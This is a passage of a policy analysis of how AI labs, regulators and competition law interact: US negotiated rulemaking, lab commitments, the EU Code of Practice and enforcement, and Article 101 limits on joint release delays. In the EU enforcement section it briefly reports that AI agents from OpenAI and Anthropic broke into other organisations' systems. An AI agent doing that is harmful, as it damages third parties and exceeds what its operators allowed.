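1. The head of an agency decides that negotiating a rule would be in the public interest. One consideration is whether the agency can assemble a balanced committee.
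2. The agency publishes the subject, the interests affected and a list of proposed members. People who expect the rule to affect them significantly, and think nobody on the list represents them, can apply for a seat.
3. The committee, normally of no more than 25 people and with at least one official, tries to reach a consensus. That means unanimity, unless the members unanimously agree on something less.
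4. If the agency accepts the result, it publishes it as a proposed rule and takes comments from everyone else.

The committee's meetings are generally open to the public, and the agency remains responsible for the final rule. Courts give a negotiated rule no more deference than any other.

A committee on review rules could include the labs and officials from August, plus Elm, an open-weight developer, a hospital, a bank and independent evaluators. Requiring unanimity would give both Meta and Elm a veto over a long review window, which is more influence than Elm has now. If the talks failed, the agency could still write its own rule.

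The Act gives agencies no new power over companies, so Congress would first have to authorise one to regulate the release of AI models. Congress could also require that agency to negotiate the rules, as it did for certain education rules under the No Child Left Behind Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

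### What happened when agencies negotiated in public

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both claims by searching government records for every negotiated rulemaking that federal agencies had begun since 1983. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations, of which they had abandoned 13, had not finished 19, and had issued final rules in 35. Those 35 made up less than 0.1% of all final rules.

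The 35 rules took an average of 835 days from the announcement of the talks to the final rule. The quickest, on when Chicago's drawbridges should open, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had negotiated the most rules, so Coglianese compared them with the agency's other work.

| | EPA's negotiated rules | Comparison group |
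|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days for 12 finished rules | 1,108 days for 150 of the agency's more substantial rules |
| Average time, if three unfinished rules had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Share challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all rules in 1987–91; 35% of significant rules under two major statutes in 1980–91 |

An earlier study had found that negotiation saved 11 months, but it covered only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. The claim that negotiation reduced lawsuits had even less support. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules were challenged in court, and the Clinton administration reported that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

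Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had the ordinary 35% chance of a challenge, six or more challenges would still occur about one time in five. But if the true rate were 20%, six or more would occur only about one time in 50. The figures are therefore good evidence against the large reduction that supporters had claimed.

Some of the lawsuits came from groups that had not taken part in the negotiations. Furniture makers, their suppliers and environmental groups negotiated a rule on wood coatings, and agreed to list some other chemicals as "of potential concern". Three chemical-industry associations that had not taken part then went to court over the list. Closed-model labs could cause the same kind of dispute if they agreed with officials on terms for open-weight models without the developers of those models.

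#### The replies

The Duke Law Journal published Coglianese's study in 1997. Philip Harter, a leading advocate of negotiated rulemaking, called the findings "fundamentally flawed" and objected that the method counted time before the talks began. Coglianese answered that he had counted time only from when an agency announced that it meant to negotiate.

Harter later added that the study had overlooked differences between the lawsuits, and that negotiated rules were better anyway. Coglianese rejected these criticisms in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) and found no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. Schuck and Kochevar think that negotiation saves time and prevents lawsuits in some cases, mainly where the parties are easy to identify and willing to compromise.

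In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) argued that speed and lawsuits were the wrong things to measure. In interviews with people who had taken part in making EPA rules, those who had negotiated a rule reported learning more and being more satisfied with the rule than those who had gone through the ordinary process. This held even after the researchers accounted for how much each participant's organisation gained from the rule. Smaller groups found the talks disproportionately expensive, but they did not seem to have less influence on the outcome.

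The difficulty is that they define legitimacy as a rule's acceptability to "those involved in its development". By that measure the August framework might do very well, since the labs at the briefing reportedly agreed to it. But a survey of participants would leave out Elm, or a hospital that lost access to a model. William Funk raised a deeper objection in the Duke issue, arguing that negotiation replaces an agency's search for the public interest with a bargain between private interests.

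Slow negotiation is a serious problem for AI rules. At the pace METR found, 835 days is almost seven doublings, and even the Chicago drawbridge rule took about one and a half. An agency with the necessary authority could instead cite good cause to issue a temporary rule within weeks, then negotiate its replacement in public. Labs would know their obligations in the meantime, and everyone else would get a hearing before a permanent rule was adopted.

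### Did companies keep their promises from 2023?

The Joint Commitment has no penalty for companies that break it, so it depends on them keeping their word. The best available evidence on whether they will is a study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examined the eight commitments made to the Biden White House. It covered the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

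They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts try to break its models' safeguards. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was just over half. Five of the six signatories of the Joint Commitment were in the study.

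| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple (lowest of the 16) | 13% |

Companies did best on promises that suited them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft, and the average for that commitment was about 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure in the abstract.) The promise most like a review rule was to share non-public information with the government, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for it, through their testing agreements.

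A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produced either. The scores also cannot show whether a company did something because it had promised to or would have done it anyway.

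Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, suited to each company's business, and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months later. The December deadlines partly meet these recommendations, but a company could keep its promise to adopt its own minimum standards by adopting very weak ones.

### Ferguson's two jobs

On 4 October President Trump named FTC chair Andrew Ferguson one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Two months later Ferguson attended the meeting at which six competitors agreed on common deadlines. If a customer complained next year that the companies had also used such meetings to coordinate their release dates, Ferguson would help decide whether the FTC should investigate talks he had taken part in.

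His two jobs conflict because the task force succeeds when rival labs agree to something, and an antitrust enforcer is supposed to be suspicious when rivals agree. He has not obviously favoured the labs. Less than three weeks before his appointment, he publicly expressed distrust of their request for an antitrust exemption.

The FTC chair's presence could also be useful, because an official who knows antitrust law can stop a conversation that drifts from security tests to launch dates. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives the chair a role in approving agreements between competitors, but only as an adviser to the attorney general.

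The courts would protect the labs from an unfair FTC chair better than they would protect the public from a lenient one. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court set aside an FTC decision because the chair had made a speech suggesting he had already made up his mind. If Ferguson voted to condemn an agreement between the labs, they could try a similar argument. But under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act. A customer who thought the FTC was ignoring a violation could not normally make the agency bring a case.

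The FTC's structure once offered some reassurance, because Congress allowed the president to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without giving such a reason, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Branch (2026) writes of "the remaking of an independent commission" in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*. A chair who fears dismissal would find it harder to challenge an agreement that the president has praised.

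Ferguson could reduce the conflict by recusing himself from any FTC decision about the task force's agreements. He could also limit his role at its meetings to advising on antitrust law, and publish a list of the subjects discussed. Handing such cases to the Justice Department would help less, because the president can also fire its leaders.

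## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom handle joint rule-making with the labs?

The European Union wrote its detailed rules for advanced AI models in a largely open process, and it has a statute to enforce them. Britain has no comparable statute, and its newest principles for AI came out of confidential talks. Competition law in both places applies to American labs that sell there, and it gives them somewhat more room than US law to argue that a joint restriction does more good than harm.

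### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so it provides for a Code of Practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, organised the drafting in four stages:

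1. The office invited interested people and organisations to apply. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included AI developers, companies that build on other firms' models, civil society groups and academics.
2. It appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) gives their number as 13.
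3. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. They received 354 written submissions on the first, by the European Commission's count.
4. They published the final text on 10 July 2025. The Commission and a board of national representatives then confirmed that companies could use it to show compliance with the Act.

The work took 283 days, about a third of the average for negotiated rules in the United States, although the experts finished more than two months late. Because the experts wrote the text themselves, no lab had the veto that each member of an American negotiating committee normally has.

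The labs got extra access to the chairs. Besides joining the working groups, model providers had their own workshops with the chairs during the four drafting rounds, as the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains. Participants could repeat what they heard at a workshop but not who had said it. The AI Office wrote general minutes for everyone else. The first workshop took place before the first draft came out, so providers could make their case to the chairs in person before other participants had a text to criticise.

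In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. Civil society groups often had to compete for the chairs' attention by posting questions on an online platform. The European Commission justified the arrangement on the grounds that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. It said the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations for the last round.

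Privileged access does not prove that the labs got what they wanted. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested in March 2025 that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. That change may have come from lobbying or from the experts' own judgement. But critics could see the change and object before the text was final, while nobody outside the talks could do the same with the labs' edits to the August framework.

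### Who signed, and what a signature changes

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. SpaceXAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

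Nvidia is not on the list either, so only three of the six companies that signed the American Joint Commitment have accepted the whole European Code. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the Joint Commitment. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list.

The Code is voluntary, but the Act is not. Meta has the same legal duties as Google and has to show in some other way that it meets them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the practical difference:

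| | A company that signs | A company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By reporting its own measures, for example with a comparison against the Code |
| What the Commission checks | Mainly whether it follows the Code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and model access | Fewer | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |

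Signing saves a company paperwork and gives it more legal certainty, but it does not create the underlying duties. A signatory that rejects a chapter, as SpaceXAI did with two, loses those benefits for the duties in that chapter. A signatory can also withdraw at any time.

The Code has no equivalent of the 30-day American review window. A lab with one of the most capable models sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by release. The Commission can also evaluate a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

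### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to fix problems and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the unit evaluating models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first test came in the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*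 (Mätzler). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the office was investigating both companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered what had happened. One difficulty is that the Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, but the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model.

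Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet fined anyone under these rules, so nobody knows how severe it will be. Both companies had signed the Code, but that did not protect them from investigation.

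### Article 101 and its four conditions

The EU's counterpart to Section 1 of the Sherman Act is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. (The AI Act has its own, unrelated Article 101, on fines.) The treaty prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and looser forms of coordination if they may affect trade between member states and their object or effect is to restrict competition. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Customers can also sue, but only for their actual loss, not the triple damages available under US law.

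If an agreement restricts competition "by object", the Commission does not have to prove that it did any harm. This is the closest European equivalent to per se illegality. But companies can in principle justify even this kind of agreement by proving all of the following:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
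3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999 the Commission used these conditions to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop making or importing their least energy-efficient models, even though it plainly restricted output. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines.

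The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to agreements between competitors. An agreement on a technical standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could meet these conditions if its founders opened it to smaller labs. The guidelines also warn that companies remain liable for an agreement that officials merely encouraged, much as the US Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum*.

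A new chapter covers agreements that pursue sustainability goals, which include social aims such as human rights as well as environmental ones. It does not mention AI safety, though labs could argue that preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids qualifies. A sustainability standard is unlikely to break the law if it meets six conditions:

- The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
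- Nobody has to join.
- Participants remain free to go beyond the standard.
- They exchange no sensitive commercial information that the standard does not require.
- Companies that stayed out can adopt the standard later on equal terms.
- Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

The last condition would be difficult for Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented labs, to meet because they have far more than 20% of the market and a 60-day delay leaves customers with an older product. They would probably have to defend the delay under the four treaty conditions.

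### A common 60-day window under the four conditions

The labs could meet the first condition with evidence that longer reviews catch dangerous faults, such as a record of what evaluators found after day 30. Citing a general fear of AI would not be enough, because the Commission expects companies to support the benefits they claim with evidence.

European law differs most from the American approach in *Professional Engineers* on the second condition. The guidelines let companies count benefits to society if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who pay, but the customers' own share of the benefit has to make up for what they lose.

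Suppose the delay costs each European subscriber €3 and reduces by 0.1 percentage points the chance of an accident that would cost the EU €100 billion. The expected benefit is €100 million, or about 22 cents for each of the EU's 450 million people. A subscriber loses €3 to gain 22 cents, so the agreement fails. If the accident would cost €2 trillion, each subscriber gains €4.44 and the agreement passes. The labs' case would therefore depend on estimates of the size and likelihood of a catastrophe.

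A fixed window would probably fail the third condition. Under the guidelines, companies may need to act together when the first to improve would lose business to the rest, which describes the labs' dilemma well. But if evaluators finish on day 20 of a 60-day window, nothing justifies the other 40 days. An agreement is also unlikely to be indispensable under the guidelines when the law already requires companies to reach the same goal, and the AI Act requires labs to evaluate their most capable models. The labs would have to show that the Act's duties leave a gap that only a joint delay can fill.

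The fourth condition is easier to meet because the labs would still compete on price, quality and features. Even an agreement covering a whole industry can pass if strong competition continues on at least one important point.

A joint promise to wait for evaluators' results and release as soon as they finish would therefore have a much better chance of complying with EU competition law than a promise to wait a fixed 60 days. The labs would have to judge this themselves, because the EU stopped approving such agreements in advance in 2004. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new legal question, but its guidance letter would not bind a national court.

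### The carmakers that agreed not to exceed the minimum

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for limiting competition over cleaner diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it revealed the arrangement.

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers held regular technical meetings, where they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also told one another how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. Each company could therefore be sure that its rivals would not clean exhaust much better than the law required.

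The Commission treated the carmakers' agreement as a restriction by object because EU law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. It did so even though the carmakers had not fixed prices and it did not accuse them of agreeing to cheat on emissions tests. It had never before punished an agreement of this kind on that ground alone, so it cut the fines by 20%. The companies settled and admitted their part in the agreement, so the decision is firmer authority than the American smog-control case, which ended with no violation proved or admitted.

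The decision implies that labs could break EU law even while obeying every review rule. Each lab may decide on its own to do no more than the rules require. But Alder, Birch and Cedar would take the same kind of risk as the carmakers if they agreed to do no more, or if they shared their plans so that none had to worry about a rival being more careful.

The Commission allowed some of what the carmakers had discussed, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add AdBlue and developing some software together. By analogy, labs could safely agree on a file format for test results or a secure way to give evaluators access to a model.

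Companies that signed the Code also meet in a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce and publishes its rules and list of members. These meetings could turn into collusion, as the carmakers' did, if a lab asked how little testing its rivals thought they could get away with. The official chairing the meeting could stop that conversation, but the official's presence would not make it legal.

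### British competition law

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains much the same prohibition and the same four conditions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, does not appear to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation. Labs can use its general guidance on competitors' agreements to plan shared tests, because it covers joint research, information exchange and technical standards.

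The most relevant precedent is the CMA's Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023. For most environmental agreements, companies may count only the benefits to customers in the affected market, but for agreements that combat climate change, they may count benefits to all British consumers. If the same rule applied to AI catastrophes, a delay that cost subscribers £30 million and saved the public £100 million could pass the second condition.

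But the CMA made the exception because of the extraordinary scale of climate change and Britain's binding commitments to reduce emissions. The guidance does not cover wider social aims, so labs cannot rely on it, though they could ask the CMA to write something similar for AI. Companies planning a green agreement can also ask the CMA for informal advice, and it does not expect to fine those that follow the advice in good faith. A similar arrangement would be useful for joint safety tests, although customers could still sue.

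Ministers can also act more directly, because the Competition Act lets them exempt agreements for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. The government did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. It could exempt a joint AI delay in the same way without a new Act of Parliament, though it does not appear to have proposed this.

In April 2025 the CMA also fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies almost £78 million, partly because the carmakers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. Labs would face a similar risk if they agreed not to tell customers about safety tests they run beyond the legal minimum.

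### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

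Accounts differ on whether the companies signed anything. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse), citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But the foundation's announcement mentions no signatures and the text lists no signatories, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's George Osborne wrote that the company welcomed the principles. The companies clearly took part, and some publicly praised the result, but the evidence that they formally signed is weak.

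The principles are very general. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The rest cover subjects such as work, education and the environment. Each principle comes with "practical implications", according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health or justice.

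The foundation did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system, and no one is required to check whether companies follow the principles. Demis Hassabis said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but said companies could not keep acting as if they alone decided what happens, according to Thesis9.

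The published text creates almost no competition risk because a promise of prudence is too vague to restrict output. Outsiders cannot judge the private talks as easily, but there is no evidence that the companies discussed release dates. Binding rules would need a separate process. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to reach a global agreement on AI, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

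### Comparison with the American route

| | Openness | Binding force | Competition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published drafts and wide participation, with some private workshops for providers | Voluntary, but a binding Act requires equivalent measures | Low if each company follows the Code independently |
| Dumfries House Principles | Confidential talks, published result | None | Very low for the text itself |
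| US August framework | A few labs saw the draft; no published text | Voluntary, under some government pressure | Low for talks with officials, higher for promises between labs |
| US Joint Commitment | No known public comment; published text | No penalties | Low while it covers only internal controls and audits |

The Code carries little competition risk, mainly because a signatory needs no promise from its rivals. Independent experts wrote the terms, the Act applies to every provider, and a company that ignores its duties faces enforcement by the Commission. The August framework depends much more on each lab believing that the others will cooperate, which gives the labs a reason to seek assurances from one another.

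Publishing the framework would not remove that reason as long as the rules stayed voluntary. A binding rule written in secret would solve most of the labs' antitrust problem but give smaller developers no chance to be heard.

If the labs agreed in Washington to delay models worldwide, EU and British competition law could apply, because customers there would also get the models late. Petitioning immunity is an American doctrine, and an exemption passed by Congress would not bind the European Commission or the CMA. Labs that wanted a lawful global delay would therefore need legal cover in at least the United States, the EU and the UK. Otherwise, they would have to limit the delay to the United States and release their models abroad first.
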